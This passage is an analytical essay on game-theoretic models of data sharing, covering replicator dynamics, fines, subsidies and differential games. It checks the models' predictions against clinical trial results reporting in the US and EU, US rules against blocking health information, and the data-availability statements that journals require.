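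The rules differ because copying spreads an option faster when its advantage is larger. At the even start, users gain 2.25 by taking data while providers lose 1.5 by releasing good data, so under copying the users change faster than the providers. Under best responses, the size of a gain or loss does not affect the speed.

People also make mistakes, more often when little is at stake. The logit rule allows for this by replacing b with 1/(1 + e^(−A)). In the low-sharing state, about 12% of regulators then enforce even though doing so lowers their payoff by 2. Fines can therefore affect behaviour in that state, and a large enough fine, F, eliminates it. A fine of 6 is too small, but 8 is enough.

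The claim that no fine can remove the no-sharing state depends on the assumption that regulators copy one another without error. If they do make errors, the size of the fine needed depends on how often, so estimating it requires evidence about real agencies.

### One regulator instead of many

In *Research on Corporate Data Sharing Policies with the Government and Incentive Mechanisms*, Shang, Men and colleagues explicitly assume that many governments and many firms meet at random. Firms in the model gain from active sharing only if enough governments cooperate, because only cooperating governments pass on revenue and improve the firms' reputations.

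A model with a population of governments can show a trap that a single national government could end by changing its policy. If full government cooperation would make active sharing worthwhile for firms, that government's decision alone is enough to take every firm past the threshold, because it does not have to wait for other governments to cooperate.

The payoffs also explain part of what Shang and colleagues call the subsidy paradox, in which high subsidies reduce sharing. A cooperating government pays the same subsidy to active and passive sharers, so the subsidy cancels out when firms choose between the two. It affects only the government, which becomes less willing to cooperate as the subsidy grows. Shang and colleagues instead attribute the paradox to firms' fear of losing their competitive advantage.

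A model with one regulator can treat enforcement as a policy chosen in advance. In the sweeps, permanent enforcement with any F above 1.7 removes the no-sharing state, because users gain from taking even poor data. Suppose F is 2 and 10% of providers and users cooperate at first. The regulator loses about 4.7 in total before enforcement begins to pay, at about time 2.7, and breaks even at about time 5.4. (As in the original model, it does not pay for the rewards.)

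A regulator that gave future payoffs the same weight as current ones would accept this loss if its horizon were longer than 5.4. A population of regulators that copied whoever was currently doing better would abandon enforcement from the same starting point. Much of the apparent difficulty of starting data sharing therefore comes from assuming that regulators cannot plan.

### Choosing how much to share

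Fan, Tao and colleagues (2022), in *Research on open and shared data from government-enterprise cooperation*, go further and let both sides plan. They use a differential game, in which parties choose how much effort to make at each moment while their choices change a shared quantity. Here that quantity is the stock K of open data. A government makes effort X, one enterprise makes effort Y, and with the paper's benchmark values the stock follows

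dK = (0.6X + 0.6Y − 0.1K) dt + 0.4√K dω.

The term 0.1K represents data going out of date. Effort costs the government X² and the enterprise Y², and the government receives 60% of the joint benefit. Fan and colleagues solve the game for three arrangements, with the following results.

| Arrangement | Government's effort | Enterprise's effort | Average long-run stock | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
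| Each decides separately | 2.4 | 1.6 | 24 | 4.4 |
| Government leads and pays half the enterprise's costs | 2.4 | 3.2 | 33.6 | 5.2 |
| They maximise their joint benefit | 4 | 4 | 48 | 6.2 |

When the two parties share costs, the enterprise doubles its effort and both end up better off. This achieves about 60% of the gain in total value that full cooperation would bring.

In Fan and colleagues' model, the stock varies by 13% of its average under full cooperation, compared with 18% when each party decides separately. Even two standard deviations below its average, the stock under full cooperation exceeds the average under either other arrangement. Caution about the size of the stock is therefore not a good reason to cooperate less, although Fan and colleagues conclude that higher returns come with higher risk and suggest that cautious parties may prefer not to cooperate fully.

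How much the parties value future benefits has a large effect in this model. At the benchmark discount rate of 0.9, a benefit one unit of time away counts for only 41% of its value. At a rate of 0.1, each party's effort under full cooperation would rise from 4 to 10, and the long-run stock from 48 to 120.

In the differential game, by contrast, the initial stock has no lasting effect. Half of the gap between the stock and its long-run average closes every 7 units of time. This follows from the assumption that the benefits of the two parties' efforts simply add up, so neither party's best effort depends on the other's. In the open-data model, good data are worth preparing only if users take them, and that dependence creates the tipping point. A differential game could include the same dependence, and would then need the same search for basins of attraction.

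## Putting real numbers on the payoffs and testing the predictions

Papers on data sharing get their payoffs in several ways, and some simply list them. *Information-Driven Integrated Healthcare* models cooperation among a lead hospital, primary care institutions and government departments in Chinese counties. It sets ten payoffs at values between 2 and 26 and all five of its coefficients at 0.5, a natural placeholder for a coefficient that nobody has measured.

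Other papers draw on outside sources. *A study on collaborative governance of excessive medical care* uses official statistics, policy documents and expert opinion, though it notes that databases and hospital surveys rarely supply behavioural probabilities or non-monetary payoffs. Yang and colleagues used industry practice and expert advice, and Guo and colleagues built their three scenarios from a literature review.

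Modelers can take the values of fines and staffing costs from statutes and budgets. These sources contain much less information about reputation, trust or losses to competitors, terms that often determine the result. In the main open-data example, the values of the benefit R₁ and the avoided loss of credibility L₁ are both guesses, and together they equal the whole cost of good data.

### Why a confirming simulation confirms only the algebra

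Li and colleagues derive the inequalities that make a corner stable, then choose values that satisfy them, run the equations and plot three curves that end at that corner. Many applied papers follow the same steps and describe the plot as verification.

Suppose sharing costs a provider 4 and a regulator that inspects everyone fines withholders. With a fine of 6, the simulated proportion of providers who share rises to 100%. With a fine of 3, it falls to zero. Both runs match the rule that the fine must exceed the cost for sharing to spread, but neither shows how large real fines or costs are. A run that contradicted the algebra would be useful because it would reveal a mistake in the code or the printed equations.

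The time axis in these models has no real units either. Doubling every payoff makes the system move twice as fast but leaves its end states unchanged. So when a model shows that penalties speed up sharing, we can't tell whether they bring it about a month or a decade sooner until someone fits the time scale to data.

*A study on collaborative governance* defends assigned values as the prevailing practice in theoretical work, and relies on transparent documentation and extensive sensitivity analysis to make up for the missing data. This is reasonable if the advice is about the direction of a change rather than its size, and if that direction holds over a wide range of values. Varying one parameter at a time doesn't show that the direction holds, because several assigned values may be wrong at once.

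In Li and colleagues' example, the stability of full cooperation is robust to errors in the values but sensitive to the assumption about who pays the rewards. When each value is drawn independently and uniformly from half to one and a half times its published figure, full cooperation is stable in about 97% of cases. The share falls to about 40% if the regulator must also pay the rewards.

### Ratios that data can reveal

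Each party's payoffs can be in a different unit, such as yuan for a firm and staff hours for a regulator. Each stability condition compares two payoffs of the same party, so multiplying all of a regulator's payoffs by ten doesn't change the stability of any corner. A modeller therefore doesn't have to value the regulator's reputation in yuan.

Observed behaviour can reveal the ratios between some payoffs. In the inspection game, the average inspection rate equals the cost of complying divided by the fine, and the average violation rate equals the cost of an inspection divided by the regulator's gain from catching a violation. If the game describes the situation correctly, observed averages of 40% and 25% would give both ratios even when none of the four amounts is known. The second ratio can also be tested, because halving the cost of an inspection should halve the violation rate.

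Changes over time reveal more. Dividing the replicator equation by x(1 − x) gives

d/dt ln(x/(1 − x)) = kA,

where k is the unknown speed of copying and A is the advantage of sharing. The quantity on the left is the rate of change of the log odds. Suppose 20% of firms share in one year and 30% the next, and the government then introduces a subsidy of 10,000 yuan, after which the share reaches 50% in a further year. The log odds rose by 0.54 in the first year and by 0.85 in the second. If nothing else changed, the subsidy accounts for the extra 0.31, so sharing must already have been worth about 17,500 yuan more than withholding. One payment of known size puts a money value on the rest.

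Records of outcomes alone may not be enough to infer payoffs. *Derivation of evolutionary payoffs from observable behavior* (2008) tries to infer payoffs from the outcomes of animal contests. One step, which calculates two probabilities describing how an animal responds to its opponent, works only if mutual cooperation or mutual selfishness never occurs. Data sharing has a similar difficulty. If two departments both share, their records look the same whether one responded to the other or both obeyed a minister.

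### Models fitted to behaviour

Data-sharing modellers could copy the way models have been calibrated to experiments on cooperation and social conventions. *Group Cooperation Diverges onto Durable Low versus High Paths* (2025) fits a copying model to public goods experiments in 134 Honduran villages, where participants chose how much to contribute to their group over ten rounds. It classifies people as high or low contributors, using the average first-round contribution as the cutoff, and fits two parameters to the rates at which people had stayed in their class or switched by the last round.

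The fitted model reproduces the overall decline in contributions and the persistence of high contributors, but it underestimates how often low contributors stay low. If data providers behave the same way, a copying model will overestimate recovery once sharing has collapsed.

*Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* (2024) describes a calibration that led to a change in the model's equations. The model has three terms, for coordination with others, inertia and following a trend. A version with only the coordination term, fitted to individual choices, could not reproduce the range of group behaviour in the experiment, but the full model matched both individuals and groups. Replicator models of data sharing have no terms for inertia or trend-following.

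A test can also examine the path a population takes, not just the equilibrium it reaches. *Testability of evolutionary game dynamics models based on experimental economics data* (2016) measures how fast a population moves at each state and how strongly it rotates. Applied to data rules, the inspection game predicts the direction of rotation, with inspections peaking about a quarter of a cycle after violations. Outsiders could check this if an agency published its inspection and violation rates every year.

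A policy can test these models if someone has measured the sharing rate over time, one payoff term changed on a known date, and the model makes a prediction that the outcome could contradict. Few policies meet all three conditions, but several come close enough to be informative.

### Missing trial results in the United States

A 2007 US law requires the sponsors of many clinical trials to post the results on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public register. The sponsors are the providers here, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is the regulator. The FDA can fine sponsors up to $10,000 a day, but RAPS's *FDA nudges sponsors, researchers to publish trial results* notes that the agency had levied no fines in the previous five years.

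In 2026 the FDA analysed a set of trials that were required to report results and found that none had been submitted for 29.6% of them. On 30 March it sent reminders to more than 2,200 sponsors and researchers about more than 3,000 trials. FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t* reports that by April the agency had issued 232 preliminary notices since 2013 and only 8 formal notices of noncompliance since 2021. In July 2026, the penalty column in the FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* enforcement table was still empty for all eight parties.

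The simplest inspection game, in which fines are the only reason to report, predicts that every sponsor would withhold results, but about 70% of the trials had submitted them. Adding a reputational benefit could make the model match this rate. However, a benefit of freely chosen size can explain any reporting rate, so it needs separate evidence.

The game's prediction that violations will be rare when inspection is inexpensive also fits poorly. The FDA can identify overdue trials from a register, so detecting violations should cost little. The regulator's main expense probably comes after detection, from notices, legal review and possible hearings. Most of the models combine detection and enforcement in a single cost of regulation, so they cannot distinguish a regulator that lacks information from one that is reluctant to act on it.

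The models also omit a sponsor's option to wait for a formal notice from FDA, then submit its results and expect to pay nothing. FDA first sends a preliminary notice and may follow it with a formal one, after which the sponsor has 30 days to correct the violation before it risks a fine. Raising the daily fine from $10,000 to $100,000 would have little effect on a sponsor that plans to wait. A shorter procedure or a charge for lateness would affect it much more.

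Formal notices may work well on the few who receive them. For each of the six notices dated before 2026, FDA's table lists a response letter three to ten months later. If those letters record corrected violations, the threat of a fine was enough and FDA did not need to impose one.

The agency has relied more on publicity. After a petition from Universities Allied for Essential Medicines, it began publishing its preliminary notices but declined to impose fines, citing its discretion, according to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*. This changed the reputation term in the payoffs but not the fine.

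The reminders of March 2026 offer a better test, because they raised the apparent chance of enforcement on a single date. If sponsors respond mainly to that chance, missing results should become rarer, then more common again once sponsors see that no fines follow. If sponsors had forgotten, they should submit the overdue results, and later cohorts should be no worse than before. Telling these two explanations apart requires a second count that uses the same method. King & Spalding's *FDA reminds sponsors and researchers to disclose clinical trial results to ClinicalTrials.gov* points out that FDA did not disclose the period covered by the 29.6% figure or the mix of drug and device trials, so outsiders cannot repeat the count.

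### Missing trial results in Europe

Under an EU regulation that took effect in 2022, sponsors of most drug trials must post a scientific summary and a plain-language one within 12 months of the trial's end, or 6 months for trials in children. The first study of compliance on the EU's register found that fewer than half of the phase II to IV trials with results due had fully complied on time. Citeline's *CTIS results in the spotlight* describes several kinds of failure, including missing summaries and summaries without basic content. Sponsors thus had at least three options: disclose fully, disclose inadequately or not disclose at all.

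The EU study counts late and incomplete reports as failures, whereas FDA's 29.6% covers only trials with no submission, so the two figures don't show that European sponsors behave worse than American ones.

*Joint response from European Medicines Regulatory Network* (2026) gives the reply of the European Medicines Agency (EMA) and national regulators to health groups that had complained about the missing results. *Half of clinical trials of medicines in Europe violate new transparency law*, by the campaign group TranspariMED, lists the measures that EMA promised: published counts, better guidance, better monitoring and reminders. These measures, none of which is a fine, lower the sponsor's cost of complying or raise its chance of embarrassment. CenterWatch's *EU Seeing Success in Trial Transparency, but Some Nations Holding Back* summarises a report predicting that sanctions will be complex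 and slow, and so perhaps little used.

Differences between countries provide something close to a comparison group. In an earlier campaign on missing results, six regulators prompted sponsors directly, while four others appeared to do little or nothing. RAPS's *Euro Roundup* reports that TranspariMED called the prompting "remarkably successful". In a model with fully informed players, a prompt without a penalty has no effect because it doesn't change any payoffs. Either the sponsors took the prompt as a sign that enforcement was coming, or they had overlooked their duty to report.

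The comparison is suggestive at best, since the regulators chose whether to prompt, and an agency with more staff may also oversee better-organised sponsors. TranspariMED and its allies have asked all 30 national regulators in Europe what they do about missing results, and a journalist has asked the sponsors why they failed to report and whether a regulator had contacted them. The answers, combined with reporting rates before and after each contact, would show whether regulators' activity or sponsors' own circumstances mattered more.

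### US rules against blocking health information

Since April 2021, US rules have prohibited hospitals, software developers and data networks from unreasonably obstructing the exchange of electronic health records. The federal Office of the National Coordinator for Health IT (ONC) tracks the problem through surveys. Its *Trends in Hospital Leaders’ Perceptions of Information Blocking* (2026) reports that the share of hospitals that perceived possible blocking by anyone fell from 42% in 2021 to 32% in 2022, 27% in 2023 and 19% in 2025.

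These figures allow a small test of the replicator equation. If the payoffs stay constant, the log odds should change by the same amount each year, so the 2022 and 2023 figures imply a value for 2025.

| Hospitals perceiving possible blocking by | 2022 | 2023 | 2025, predicted | 2025, reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| any party | 32% | 27% | 19% | 19% |
| state, regional or local exchanges | 20% | 15% | 8% | 8% |
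| health care providers | 12% | 9% | 5% | 13% |
| developers of certified record software | 22% | 12% | 3% | 9% |

The first two predictions are correct to the nearest percentage point, slightly better than the 17% and 5% that a straight line would have predicted. The last two are wrong, and reported blocking by providers even rose. The equation's smooth path therefore describes only some of these groups. A change in payoffs could explain the others, but anyone making that argument would need to identify the change and show that it happened.

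The measure counts hospitals that noticed a problem rather than organisations that caused one, so hundreds of hospitals could be reporting the same obstructive developer. The survey's results on providers are also mixed. Between 2023 and 2025, more hospitals reported possible blocking by providers overall, but fewer reported that other providers refused to exchange data (9% to 6%), favoured their own partners (22% to 12%) or created artificial barriers (19% to 14%).

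Fines probably don't explain the decline. The rules allow penalties of up to $1 million per violation for developers and networks, and lower Medicare payments for providers. Yet *Information blocking enforcement has arrived* (August 2026), by the law firm Parsons Behle & Latimer, reports that nobody had publicly received a penalty. Most of the decline also came before the government's crackdown, which was announced in autumn 2025. The first letters of nonconformity went to software developers in February 2026, which Alston & Bird's *Information Blocking Enforcement Enters a New Phase* (2026) treats as the start of active enforcement.

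Fear of future penalties, better software, or staff who had learned the rules may all have contributed. The hospital series can't be used to separate these effects, partly because it starts in the year the rules took effect and so has no earlier baseline. A separate survey of organisations that run health information exchanges includes earlier data. More than 90% of them reported possible blocking in 2019, compared with 71% in 2025 (Olsen, 2026, *Fewer health information exchanges say they experience info blocking*). ONC's *Trends in State, Local, and Regional Health Information Organizations’ Experiences* cautions that these reports are also perceptions, and that whether a practice counts as blocking depends on the facts of each case.

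Complaints have moved in the opposite direction. ONC's *Information Blocking Claims* (2026) reports 1,888 submissions to its online portal from April 2021 to spring 2026, or about 31 a month. By 31 July the total exceeded 2,500, or roughly 150 a month since the spring. Patients filed the most complaints, and providers were the most frequent target. The surge followed the government's appeal for reports, so it probably reflects more reporting rather than more blocking. Using complaints to measure violations would therefore make the crackdown appear to have increased blocking.

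Patients here do some of the regulator's detection, like the careful buyers in the data-trading model. This takes the regulator little effort, but handling complaints takes more. According to HHS OIG's *Information Blocking*, the health department's inspector general assesses each complaint against its priorities, opens a case, and then gathers documents and conducts interviews.

The letters of early 2026 went to developers and not to hospitals, so a sharper test is now possible. Healthcare Dive reports that developers found to have blocked data could also lose certification for their products, and their customers could then lose incentive payments. If penalties drive behaviour, blocking by developers should fall relative to blocking by providers in the next survey. If both fall together, a common cause is more likely.

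### Data that researchers promise to share

Medical journals increasingly require authors to state whether others can have their data, and many authors reply that data are "available on request". If authors can share the data, promise them without delivering, or promise nothing, such a rule penalises only the last option. Authors also give up less by making an empty promise than by keeping a real one, so the models clearly predict that the rule will increase promises but not sharing.

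The results of *Data Sharing and Reanalyses Among Randomized Clinical Trials Published in Surgical Journals* fit this prediction. The study compares 65 trials published before an editors' policy on data-sharing statements with 65 published after it. The share of trials with a statement rose from zero to 16.9%, but the investigators could obtain data from only two trials (3.1%) in each period. The teams behind five of the later trials offered data on request, but none of them replied. Because the samples are small, the true rate after the policy could have been as high as about one in ten, so the study rules out a large effect but not a modest one.

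In other studies, more authors sent their data when asked, but they were still a small minority. *Has open data arrived at the British Medical Journal (BMJ)?* sampled articles from 2009 to 2015 and emailed 38 authors who had indicated that their data were available. Sixteen replied and six sent data. A much larger study by Gabelica and colleagues, described in *Breaking the silence of sharing data in medical research*, covered 1,792 papers whose authors had promised data on reasonable request. Only 6.9% of those authors supplied the data in usable form.

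Archer, Barks and colleagues (2025), in *Data sharing statements*, examined 2,941 clinical articles and emailed 419 authors who had offered data to ask whether they were able and willing to share it. Of the 137 who replied, 43 said yes, which is 31% of those who replied and 10% of those contacted. The researchers did not ask anyone to send data, so nobody knows how many would have done so. They therefore overstate their result when they state in the abstract that only 31% ultimately provided access.

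In the same study, 90% of cardiology articles carried a statement if the journal required one for every paper, against 6% if the journal had no policy. But *Annals of Emergency Medicine* also required a statement, and only 5% of its articles complied, while *Circulation* reached 96%. Since both journals had the same rule, the difference probably lies in whether editors held up papers without a statement. An editor can check for a statement in seconds before publication. Checking that the data exist takes longer, and authors don't have to keep a promise to send them until after publication, when the editor has little leverage.

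Depositing the data before publication would remove that delay. Federer, Belter and colleagues (2018), in *Data sharing in PLOS ONE*, studied 47,593 papers published under a policy that made repositories the preferred place for data. Missing data availability statements became rarer over the two years, but only about 20% of statements pointed to a repository. If a journal withheld publication until it had a working link to the data, it would change the author's payoff for sharing the actual data, and the models predict that sharing would then rise. Comparing journals before and after such a change could test that prediction.

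A similar comparison for open government data would need to measure both quality and use. In Li and colleagues' model, good data attract users, and users make good data worth preparing, so quality and use should rise or fall together. Download counts don't measure quality, so a city could audit a sample of datasets for errors and trace the products built on them, before and after it changed one term, such as the budget for cleaning data.

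### Reasons that the payoff tables leave out

Researchers rarely mention fines or rewards when they explain why they do not share data. *Complementary, alternative, and integrative medicine researchers' practices and perceived barriers* reports a survey in which 37% of respondents worried about unintended uses of their data, 32% about misinterpretation and 29% about patients' privacy. About a quarter did not know how to prepare data for sharing. A modeller can represent the worries as a lower payoff from sharing, but researchers who do not know how to prepare their data may be unable to comply. Penalising them won't produce usable data unless somebody also trains them or does the work for them.

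Money and staff matter for a similar reason. Archer and colleagues found that, after journals introduced a requirement, unfunded studies were much less likely than industry-funded ones to include a statement. A model with one provider population and one average cost leaves out this difference, so it can't show that the same penalty might be unnecessary for funded teams but ineffective against unfunded ones.

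Reminders seem to work on some people and not on others. Savage and Vickers (2009), in *Empirical Study of Data Sharing by Authors Publishing in PLoS Journals*, asked ten authors for data that the journals' rules obliged them to share. Four refused, and a reminder changed none of their answers. If the European prompts succeeded, they probably reached sponsors who had forgotten to report or had not got round to it, rather than those who had decided against it. The replicator equation treats forgetting, delay and refusal as the same strategy.

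An upfront cost can also keep providers from sharing when the yearly payoffs favour it. Suppose sharing would gain a provider 1 a year but requires a single outlay of 3 on software and training. A provider that looks only two years ahead would not switch. The eigenvalue test uses only the yearly payoffs, so it would classify the state without sharing as unstable. A one-time grant of 3 would solve this problem, whereas a permanent subsidy would waste money.

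The effect of professional norms is harder to separate from that of rules. In Archer and colleagues' sample, 96% of articles in leading general medical journals carried a statement, against 14% in orthopaedic surgery, but the general journals also had stricter policies. The *World Journal of Emergency Surgery* only recommended a statement, yet 88% of its articles had one, which suggests that rules are not the only influence. However, it published only 32 of the articles in the sample, and its editors may have asked for statements.

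Legal doubt can lead a hospital to withhold records, and a larger fine may not fix this. A hospital that releases records to avoid breaking the blocking rules may break a privacy law instead. Suppose sharing costs 4, blocking brings a fine of 10 and an unlawful release brings a fine of 30. A hospital that sees a 30% chance that a release is unlawful expects to lose 4 + 9 = 13 by sharing, so it withholds. Clear guidance that cut the chance to 10% would reduce that loss to 7, and the hospital would share with no change in either fine. *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* (Landi, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the US health department postponed its proposed changes to the blocking rules. Hospitals therefore still don't know what the revised rules will require of them.
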